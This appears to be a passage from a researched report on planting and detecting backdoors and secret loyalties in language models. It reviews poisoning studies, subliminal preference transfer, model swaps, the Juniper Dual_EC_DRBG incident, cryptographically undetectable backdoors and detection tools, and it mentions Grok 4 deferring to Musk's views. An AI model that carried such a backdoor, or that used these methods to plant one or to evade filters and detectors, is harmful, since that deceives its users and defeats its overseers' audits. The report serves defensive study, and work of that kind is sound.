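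Kwon and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4 as a real-world warning. In July 2025, the deployed model systematically looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had deliberately instilled it. Most of the evidence on secret loyalties comes from a small group of researchers. Kwon's eleven co-authors include Banerjee, Lamerton and Roger, so agreement among their papers is not independent confirmation.

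### Public web data

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison a model's pre-training data. The attacker needs no access to the developer but cannot be sure that their text will pass its filters, enter the training set or have the intended effect.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally received proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

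The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The backdoor in these experiments made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised the poisoned models' perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, they wrote normally. An attacker could use such a backdoor to disrupt a service, but it would not reveal users' secrets or influence their decisions. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. In a second experiment, they taught an existing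 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

The amount of poisoned text required is therefore unlikely to stop a state. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 percent of a common pre-training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share of poisoned text in the training data of their largest models.

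Other steps may be harder. The researchers put their documents directly into the training set, so no filter could remove them. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. More complex behaviours might need more documents. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. That fits the trend, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

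Banerjee and Aarne also write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, a deployed open-weight Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. The text supposedly let users get past the model's safety rules. The source Banerjee and Aarne cite is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming the claim would require evidence that R1 had trained on the text and that the text caused the behaviour. A successful bypass isn't enough, because users can often get past a model's safety rules with prompts alone. This reported demonstration therefore doesn't prove that public poisoning works against a commercial model.

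### Post-training data

Post-training data gives an attacker more control, but most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne write that an attacker normally needs an insider, who can study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. They suspect that companies expect attacks to come from outside and so check this data less carefully than web text.

Some attackers could tamper with a model without working for its developer. Developers often buy example answers from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues suggest that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors, though they note that researchers have studied this route less than web poisoning. Developers may also train on users' ratings, which lets an outsider give high ratings to answers they want the model to repeat.

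Souly and colleagues tested this stage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. This backdoor is more useful than one that produces gibberish, since anyone who knows the trigger can get answers that the model refuses to give to others.

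Poisoned examples of this type contain the trigger in plain text, so a filter can search for it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a simple count of unusual words could identify every poisoned sample in an older backdoor dataset, then tested a method that leaves no such clues.

The research started from a 2025 discovery called subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls generated strings of random numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. But the effect nearly vanished when the two models had different starting weights. This made it unpromising as an attack, because an outsider would need a copy of the model that the developer was about to train.

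Draganov and colleagues produced a similar effect between unrelated models. They instructed a "teacher" model to favour a certain target and had it write short answers to ordinary questions, such as how to convert a temperature. They then filtered out every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. For example, a preference could pass from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers suspect that models learn shared associations between wording and subjects during pre-training, and that the answers carried faint traces of the teacher's preference, but they have not identified those traces.

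The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. One defence was an AI judge that knew the target and how the attack worked. Another had a different model reword every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, for example. The first results column is a baseline in which the researchers only discarded a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

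| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge failed because it flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned samples. Rewording was more effective than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions from both defences marginal. It cut the figure for Stalin by three quarters, and in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the figure for Reagan from 78 to 24 percent. But neither defence reliably removed the preference. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which a defender would not normally have, stopped only one of the four attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini.

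A state would find the method unreliable for other reasons. The same teacher produced a 96 percent preference for Reagan in one Qwen model and 6 percent in a newer Gemma model. For Catholicism, the figures were 12 and 38 percent. In most experiments, every training example came from the teacher. When the researchers diluted the poison, the result depended on the poisoned share of the data and not on the number of poisoned samples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A few hundred planted documents would therefore probably achieve nothing. The attacker would need to supply a large part of a dataset, for instance by publishing one that developers adopt.

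The planted behaviour was also modest, since naming a favourite politician is much less than working for that politician. Draganov and colleagues did plant a conditional version, in which a mention of Reagan made models more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Using Catholicism to trigger a preference for Reagan worked much worse. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice patterns that the automated filters missed.

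A model can also acquire a trigger that never appears in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne summarise this finding from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. Because a model generalises from its training examples, it can learn both a trigger and a response that none of them contains. In a related experiment by the same team, training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona.

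Each example in such a dataset can look harmless, so a filter that examines them one by one may find nothing wrong. A defender who knows the attack does better. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge caught every poisoned sample in the Hitler data and in another dataset by Betley's team, about Israeli dishes. A word count also caught every poisoned sample in the Hitler data, but none in the dishes data. Inductive backdoors therefore seem easier to filter than Phantom Transfer if the defender knows what to look for.

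### Changing or replacing the weights

To overwrite a model's weights, an attacker needs access to the systems where the developer stores the model or to a channel through which users receive it, but does not need to influence the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne give crude changes to the weights a low priority because they leave traces. Setting many weights to zero is visible in the file. Adding random noise suddenly raises the model's prediction errors, which the developer can compare with those of copies saved during training. Both changes damage the model, though, and an attacker who wants to subvert it would avoid such obvious effects.

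A greater concern is a model swap, in which the attacker trains a doctored version of the model elsewhere and substitutes it for the original. This gives the attacker more control than poisoning a dataset, because they can inspect, correct and test the model before anyone else sees it. They could also use cryptography to tie the backdoor to a secret key. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A developer can sign the checksum of each saved copy and verify it at the next stage. This would expose a swap made between two stages, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed the checksum.

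### A base model that others adapt

A state can also put an implant into a base model and wait for other developers to build on it. To do this, it needs access to the original developer's training process or that developer's cooperation. The state controls the base model but not what other developers do with it afterwards. They may fine-tune it on their own data, merge its weights with those of other models, or distil it (train a new model to reproduce its outputs).

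*Sleeper Agents*, published by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known test of whether backdoors survive ordinary safety training. The researchers trained backdoors into language models, including some that responded to dates, and then tried to remove them. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Models don’t have passports* that the backdoors could persist through training on example answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to Lamerton and Roger, adversarial training could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Later work by some of the *Sleeper Agents* researchers showed that simple measurements inside the models could detect these particular backdoors.

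Hubinger's team added its backdoors after pre-training, so the experiment does not show whether a backdoor planted through web data would survive post-training. Souly and colleagues cite a closer test, a 2024 study by Zhang and others, in which backdoors that made models output gibberish were planted during pre-training and survived two common kinds of post-training. But its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

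Researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch to German. It worked almost every time at first, then slowly lost its effect over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. Versions that had worked equally well at the start faded at different rates, and the researchers could not explain why. Someone planting a backdoor would therefore find it hard to predict how much of it would remain after another company adapted the model.

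Someone planting a backdoor can design it to survive later changes to the model. Chang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that a backdoor survived fine-tuning, and a 2024 experiment in which specially constructed backdoors passed from one model to another through distillation. Because both teams designed their backdoors to last, the results do not show how often an ordinary one would survive. Merging a backdoored model with clean ones might, at a guess, dilute the planted behaviour, but Chang and colleagues cite no comparable experiment on merging.

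Phantom Transfer is evidence that a trait can also spread between models without anyone sharing weights. Developers often train on text written by another company's model, and a preference could pass to their own model through that text. This requires a high share of poisoned text, so it is more likely when a single model has written most of the data.

### Models whose origin is not apparent

Inheritance matters more when users don't know what a model descends from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese startup. The files that come with a model may not reveal such a connection. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, and developers such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use much the same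 building blocks. The file doesn't show whether a developer trained the weights from scratch or copied them.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry remains detectable after another company has trained and renamed it. They studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA openly documents that some Nemotron models started from the weights of Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Others started from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own weights.

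The researchers compared models by their weights and, separately, by their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they listed the 15 models in a catalogue with the most similar weights and the 100 with the most similar responses, then counted how many of these were Qwen models. If Nemotron and Qwen were unconnected, the proportion of Qwen models in these lists should be roughly the same as in the whole catalogue.

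| Documented starting weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

On average, the models with Qwen weights still resembled Qwen after NVIDIA had trained them further, but individual models varied widely. Measured by behaviour, the Qwen share ranged from 0 to 54 percent for models with Qwen weights and from 1 to 38 percent for models with NVIDIA's own weights. Because these ranges overlap, a single score cannot reveal where a model came from. The researchers already knew the models' origins from NVIDIA's documents, so the study does not establish that these methods would expose an origin that someone had tried to conceal. They did not look for an implant or show that any particular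 behaviour had passed from Qwen to Nemotron.

The results undermine the use of a publisher's nationality as a test of safety. A government that bans Chinese publishers could still be running a model that began as Chinese weights. Chang and colleagues point out that such a ban can also be too broad, because a foreign publisher may have no access to an open-weight model that a user runs on their own computers. That lack of access protects against data theft and remote changes, but it protects less against an implant, because a planted behaviour is already in the weights and can operate without any connection to the planter.

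Records of a model's ancestry would help, but they can miss models that have only trained on another model's text. Cisco's definition of ancestry, for example, includes formal distillation but leaves these models out. NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate training data, and the researchers suggest that this may be why models with NVIDIA's own weights behave somewhat like Qwen, although differences between the two catalogues could also explain it. Under Cisco's definition, a preference that spread through training text, as in Phantom Transfer, could enter a model with no recorded link to its source.

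## Whether a backdoor can serve only the state that planted it

A state that hides a backdoor in a widely used product also exposes any of its own companies and agencies that use the product. It therefore wants to be the only one who can use the backdoor. US officials call this kind of exclusive access NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, applies the term to American intelligence capabilities that adversaries cannot match, even if they know about them. The advantage may come from access to the cables that carry the world's communications, from American companies that hold valuable data, or from the NSA's mathematicians and supercomputers. A backdoor with a secret key seems to offer a firmer guarantee of exclusive access, because a rival without the key would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how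 to solve.

"Nobody but us" combines three separate claims: outsiders cannot compute the key, cannot detect the backdoor, and cannot take over the mechanism and use it with their own key.

As far as the public knows, nobody can compute the key to Dual_EC_DRBG, the number d in P = dQ, from the public constants P and Q. Doing so would require a method that broke elliptic-curve cryptography in general. Outsiders had worked out by 2005 that such a key could exist, but they could not tell whether anyone had it. Anyone able to replace Q in a product could take over the backdoor by choosing a new Q whose d they knew, and the generator would seem to work as before. An intruder did this to the American company Juniper Networks.

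### How Juniper's firewalls came to depend on the generator

Juniper's NetScreen devices combined a firewall, which controls who can reach a network, with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic crossing the internet. Customers included major banks, the Department of Defense and nine of the top ten telecommunications companies, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021).

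In October 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the software. Juniper appeared to have two protections. It used its own point Q instead of NSA's, although NIST knew of nobody who had generated their own points. It also used Dual_EC_DRBG's output only to seed a second generator, X9.31, which should have hidden the raw output that an attacker needs.

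A programming error disabled the second generator, X9.31. The software counted the bytes it had produced and was supposed to run X9.31 until the count reached 32. But the routine that fetched a new seed from Dual_EC_DRBG used the same counter and left it at 32. It also left the seed in the memory reserved for the final result. X9.31 therefore never ran, and the device returned raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The previous version of ScreenOS had fetched a new seed only once every 10,000 requests. By default, the new version fetched one at every request, so the error affected all of them.

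The same release changed how the devices set up VPN connections. The two ends of a connection send each other a nonce, a random value meant to be used once, and each end picks a secret number that helps determine the encryption keys. ScreenOS took both values from Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper also lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32. The attack requires at least 26 bytes from a single point, so it would have been impractical with 20-byte nonces. Each 32-byte nonce contained all 30 bytes that the generator releases from one point, plus two bytes from the next point, which an attacker could use to check a guess. The researchers knew of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes.

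An attacker who recovers the generator's state can calculate later outputs but not earlier ones, so the attack works only if the device generates the nonce before the secret number. The new version generated supplies of both in advance and replenished the nonces first. An attacker who recorded a single VPN connection could therefore often decrypt it without seeing any other traffic.

Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this on a real NetScreen device. They installed a Q whose d they knew, set up VPNs in three configurations, and decrypted a connection to each from that connection's recorded packets. In other configurations, one older authentication method stopped the attack by encrypting the nonces, and another forced the attacker to guess a password as well.

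As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. The attack depended on four of them, and a fifth, the stock of nonces, made it easier. The combination looks suspicious, but no one can tell from the software alone why the changes were made. An accredited laboratory missed the error when it certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator.

### The intruder's constant

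By August 2012 somebody had changed Juniper's source code, replacing the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in a self-test of the generator. Juniper then distributed the altered code in official releases for more than three years. The change presumably allowed the intruder to decrypt the traffic. Before it, only someone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q could have done so, and possibly nobody knew it.

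In October 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Juniper said that ScreenOS used Dual_EC_DRBG in a way that "should not be vulnerable", citing its own Q and the second generator, X9.31. By then, Juniper's current software contained the intruder's Q, and X9.31 had been inactive for five years.

On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. One part of the code was a fixed password that gave anyone who knew it full control of a device. Checkoway and colleagues date the password to April 2013 or earlier, while Bloomberg reports that hackers added it in 2014. The other part let anyone who could monitor VPN traffic decrypt it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier version of Checkoway and colleagues' study, quotes Juniper's warning that there was no way to detect whether anyone had exploited this vulnerability.

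Outside researchers compared the altered software with the repaired version and found the changed Q within days. According to Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), Juniper's use of Dual_EC_DRBG had received little publicity until that week. Juniper's first repair, made two years after NIST had advised against using the generator, restored the constant from 2008. The researchers complained that Juniper had not explained how it picked that constant or why it used the generator, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Juniper Networks will drop code tied to National Security Agency*. Juniper removed the generator in 2016.

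In a 2020 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper denied that its use of Dual_EC_DRBG had caused or aided the intrusion. Green responded in CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* that this was technically true, because the hackers did not break in through the generator. But once inside, they could use it for their own purposes.

The generator made the tampering easier to hide, but it was not essential. As the password shows, anyone who can rewrite a product's source code can add a backdoor. With the generator in place, the intruder only had to change a constant, and no test of the output could reveal the difference. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding this kind of access to a product without such a generator would require far more invasive changes, which reviewers would be more likely to notice. The Juniper case does not show how large that advantage is, because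 the same review found both the crude password and the altered constant.

### What rests on Bloomberg's report

The software does not show why Juniper adopted Dual_EC_DRBG or who replaced Q. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Department of Defense had insisted on the generator and made it a condition of some future contracts. The employees said that Juniper knew about the suspected backdoor and that some of its engineers were worried, but the company wanted to satisfy a large customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. Juniper's statements support part of this account. According to CyberScoop, Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added the generator "at the request of a customer", but refused to name the customer.

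Even if the Pentagon did make this demand, that would not prove that NSA could read the traffic. Juniper used a different Q from NSA's, so NSA would have needed the d for Juniper's Q. No public evidence shows that anybody had it.

Bloomberg also reported that APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had replaced Q. It cited two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document it had reviewed. By their account, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed the theft in 2012 but mistook it for an attempt to steal trade secrets. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed all cyberattacks and also opposed accusations made without conclusive evidence.

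In a 2020 letter, Juniper blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming a country, and CyberScoop noted that the US government had not published an assessment of who was responsible. No victims other than Juniper had come forward by 2021, so it remains unproven that anyone decrypted a customer's traffic. The NSA told Wyden's office in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the incident, but later said it could not find it.

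### Trigger phrases and digital signatures

Someone using the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor only has to listen and never reveals the secret value d. To activate a triggered backdoor in an AI model, the state that planted it must get the trigger into the model's input, where whoever runs the model can record it. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, anyone who sees it can reuse it. A long random phrase may be impossible to guess, but it can leak from a log or from the poisoned training data.

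A planter who wants lasting exclusive access therefore needs triggers that others cannot copy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make them for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

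The method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. The dishonest company adds a signature check alongside the normal classifier. The check treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise the model behaves normally.

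If the signature scheme is secure, no one without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even thorough testing of the model's answers will therefore not expose the backdoor. Someone who sees a doctored application cannot use it to doctor another, because a different application needs a different signature. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

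However, the proof does not guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from someone who has the weights. The check also contains a public key that plays much the same role as Q in Juniper's firewalls. An intruder who found this key and could edit the model might replace it with their own. This inference from the design suggests that an intruder could take over a backdoor even if its original key were unbreakable.

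### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers used for training

In their other construction, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The planter runs the normal training algorithm on data the customer chose and tampers only with the randomness used in training.

The proof covers a simple type of model called a random Fourier feature network. The network combines an input with a set of random weights, takes the cosine of each result, and sums the cosines after multiplying each by an output weight. The sign of the total determines the category. Training adjusts only the output weights.

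The planter draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. The total therefore changes sign, and the model gives the opposite answer.

Detecting the pattern would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Proof that the company had run the right algorithm on the right data would not be enough, because the customer would also need to know that the random numbers had been generated honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, or that several independent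 servers could generate them together. Either method would serve the same purpose as a nothing-up-my-sleeve number.

The drawback of hiding the backdoor this well is that others can learn to activate it. The planter activates it by adding the same key to every input, so an observer who sees one doctored input can doctor any other.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another small network with one layer of random weights. Language models are much larger, and training changes their initial random weights over many steps. The researchers call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive such training.

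### Combining secrecy with exclusive access

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that a backdoor can be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights. The proof assumes that even an honest developer scrambles each model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites programs so that if two programs of equal size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which one produced a given scrambled version.

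Before obfuscating the model, the dishonest developer adds a check that opens the backdoor only if the input contains a valid signature and a secret seed that generates a number stored in the model. If the stored number were truly random, almost certainly no seed would generate it, and the check would never succeed. The model would then behave exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. But nobody can efficiently tell a truly random number from one generated from a secret seed, so a model with a working backdoor is also indistinguishable from a clean one.

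| Construction | Where the planter intervenes | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Can an observer reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Finished model | Not proven | No |
| Altered random numbers | Training randomness | Yes, in certain simple networks | Yes |
| Signature and seed in a scrambled model | Between training and release | Yes, if honest developers also scramble their models | No |

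Each result depends on unproven but widely used cryptographic assumptions, and the result for scrambled models also requires indistinguishability obfuscation to be possible. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve it, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical. A state would also struggle to use this method in an open-weight model, because a scrambled model would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger inside ordinary-looking text.

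### Why poisoned examples cannot hide a cryptographic lock

All three constructions require control over the model or its training process. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a state able only to poison training data faces a further obstacle. The paper is a recent preprint that other researchers have had little time to examine.

Kaneko's argument concerns the hidden rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The rule may be as simple as "the input contains this phrase" or much more complex. The attacker uses it to label a set of examples, pairing the triggers with the planted response and the other inputs with normal responses. The proof assumes that information about the rule enters training only through these labels.

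If the attack works, the model gives the planted response to most new triggers and rarely to anything else, so anyone who can run the model on an input can tell whether it is probably a trigger. The model has therefore learned a working version of the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can use the same training process to learn the rule too.

The defender's copy is about as accurate as the backdoor itself. If triggers and other inputs are equally common, and the backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers and wrongly responds to 2 percent of other inputs, the copy can be expected to err on 3.5 percent of all inputs.

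No efficient attacker can plant a rule through labels, either, if no efficient method can learn that rule from examples. A signature check is useful to the attacker because observers cannot learn from examples to produce or recognise valid signatures, but for the same reason a model cannot learn the check from poisoned data. Adding a secret key does not help, because a defender with full access can read a key in the model's input, and a key in the weights can have got there only through the labels.

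### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender trained another copy of the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

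In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the total by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range of average accuracies across the four models. Guessing would have an accuracy of about 50 percent.

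| Rule | Trigger examples | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% |
| Easy | 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| Easy | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| Easy | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the easy rule, the attacker and the defender improved together. With the hard rule, both failed on new inputs. The attacker's models correctly classified 82 to 87 percent of their own training examples, but they had memorised much of the data without learning the rule. Both rules involved a secret, so secrecy alone did not stop the defender from reconstructing the easy one. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training could not learn the hard rule.

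In another test, an input was a trigger only if it contained every phrase on a secret list of one to ten. The attacker and the defender again needed similar numbers of examples. Kaneko then gave the defender no labelled examples and used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the backdoored model. With one or two phrases, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually failed.

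This defender still had an unrealistic advantage, because the search looked for inputs that produced the hostile sentence. Someone examining a suspect model would not normally know the planted response. The defender also reconstructed three published types of backdoor, which used sentence structure, writing style or word patterns as triggers, with 80 to 88 percent accuracy, compared with 79 to 90 percent for the attacker.

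### Who could expect exclusive access

Kaneko's result does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, and defenders may never collect any if the planter chooses a rare trigger and seldom uses it. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying the rule. An attacker who poisons data can therefore still keep exclusive use of a backdoor for years, but only as long as the trigger stays secret.

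The proof also does not apply if information about the rule reaches the model in some other way, such as through the weights, the training randomness or an outside service that the model consults. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and others that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Poisoned inputs optimised to convey a secret key are another exception, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic security with them.

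These results suggest that an outsider who plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples cannot expect cryptography to keep others from using it. A state that controls the weights or the training randomness, for instance through an insider or a cooperative developer, might get that protection. This is an inference, and nobody has proved that a backdoor in a large language model trained in the normal way can be both undetectable to someone with the weights and impossible for observers to reuse. Even such a backdoor would not stop a rival from putting an altered version into the copies that users receive, as Juniper's intruder did.

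## Finding an implant, and proving that it was deliberate

An investigator who suspects an implant in an AI model has four tasks: detecting hidden behaviour, recovering its trigger, removing the behaviour, and showing who planted it. The investigator can complete some of these without the others. Juniper found and removed the intruder's constant in its firewalls, but the case against a particular intruder still depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources and an unpublished document.

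An investigator's chances of finding an implant depend on what they can examine. Black-box methods use only a model's answers, which any customer can see. White-box methods also use the weights, so they can measure what happens inside the model as it runs. Anyone can use white-box methods on an open-weight model, but a company that keeps its weights private decides who may examine them.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

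In February 2026 Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner for open-weight models. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the scanner tries to recover poisoned examples from it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner has the model generate text, looks for recurring strings, and treats them as candidate triggers. It then ranks the candidates by their effect on the model's predictions and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one.

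An investigator using Microsoft's scanner does not need to know the planted response in advance, unlike the defender in Kaneko's search experiment. In a test on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. It offers no formal guarantee and works mainly on fixed triggers. It may miss a trigger that depends on context, especially if the planter has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

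*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on its own backdoor, which concerned Harry Potter and was activated only by an obsessive tone. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This was a harder case than the fixed phrases that the scanner handles best, because a tone need not leave a recurring string. The paper did not test the scanner's later steps.

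Other triggers are even harder to write down. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites one experiment in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model and another in which it was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation.

A backdoor may also respond to words that its planter never chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that replacing the original triggers of several backdoors with different words still produced harmful answers, and that moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference. This makes a backdoor easier to find by accident and weakens the planter's exclusive access. But an investigator who finds a working trigger cannot assume that the planter chose it, which matters if the exact wording is used to identify the planter.

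White-box methods can also catch a backdoor at the moment it activates, even if nobody has found the trigger. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, detected the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors this way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the probes scored above 99 percent on a standard measure of how often a classifier rates a random triggered case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Some of the probes were trained on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger. However, a planter who knew about a probe might train the model to evade it, and the same signal may not exist in other models.

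The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI on detecting hidden backdoors in AI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) lists test teams from NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory among its authors. NIST, which once standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, has therefore helped to evaluate tools for finding backdoors.

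### Poisoned image models that passed inspection

Several of the best-known detectors were made for image classifiers. *BadBone* (2026) describes an attack on backbones, which are general image models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The researchers poisoned six models and tested published defences on them.

For each label, such as "cat" or "truck", a defence called Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would make the model give that label to any image. A backdoor is a shortcut to one label, so that label's pattern should be unusually small, and Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when it finds such a pattern. It classed all six poisoned models as clean. So did ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push the model strongly towards one label.

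The search for one favoured label missed all six backdoors, both targeted and untargeted. The untargeted ones were harder to find this way because they caused wrong answers without favouring a particular label. Another defence, D-BR, tries to remove a backdoor, but it failed and made the model worse at its normal task.

These models classified small images, so the results do not carry over directly to language models. But a state that plants a backdoor in a language model has the same advantage, because it can download any published detector, run it on the doctored model before release, and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

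### Auditing a model with a secret loyalty

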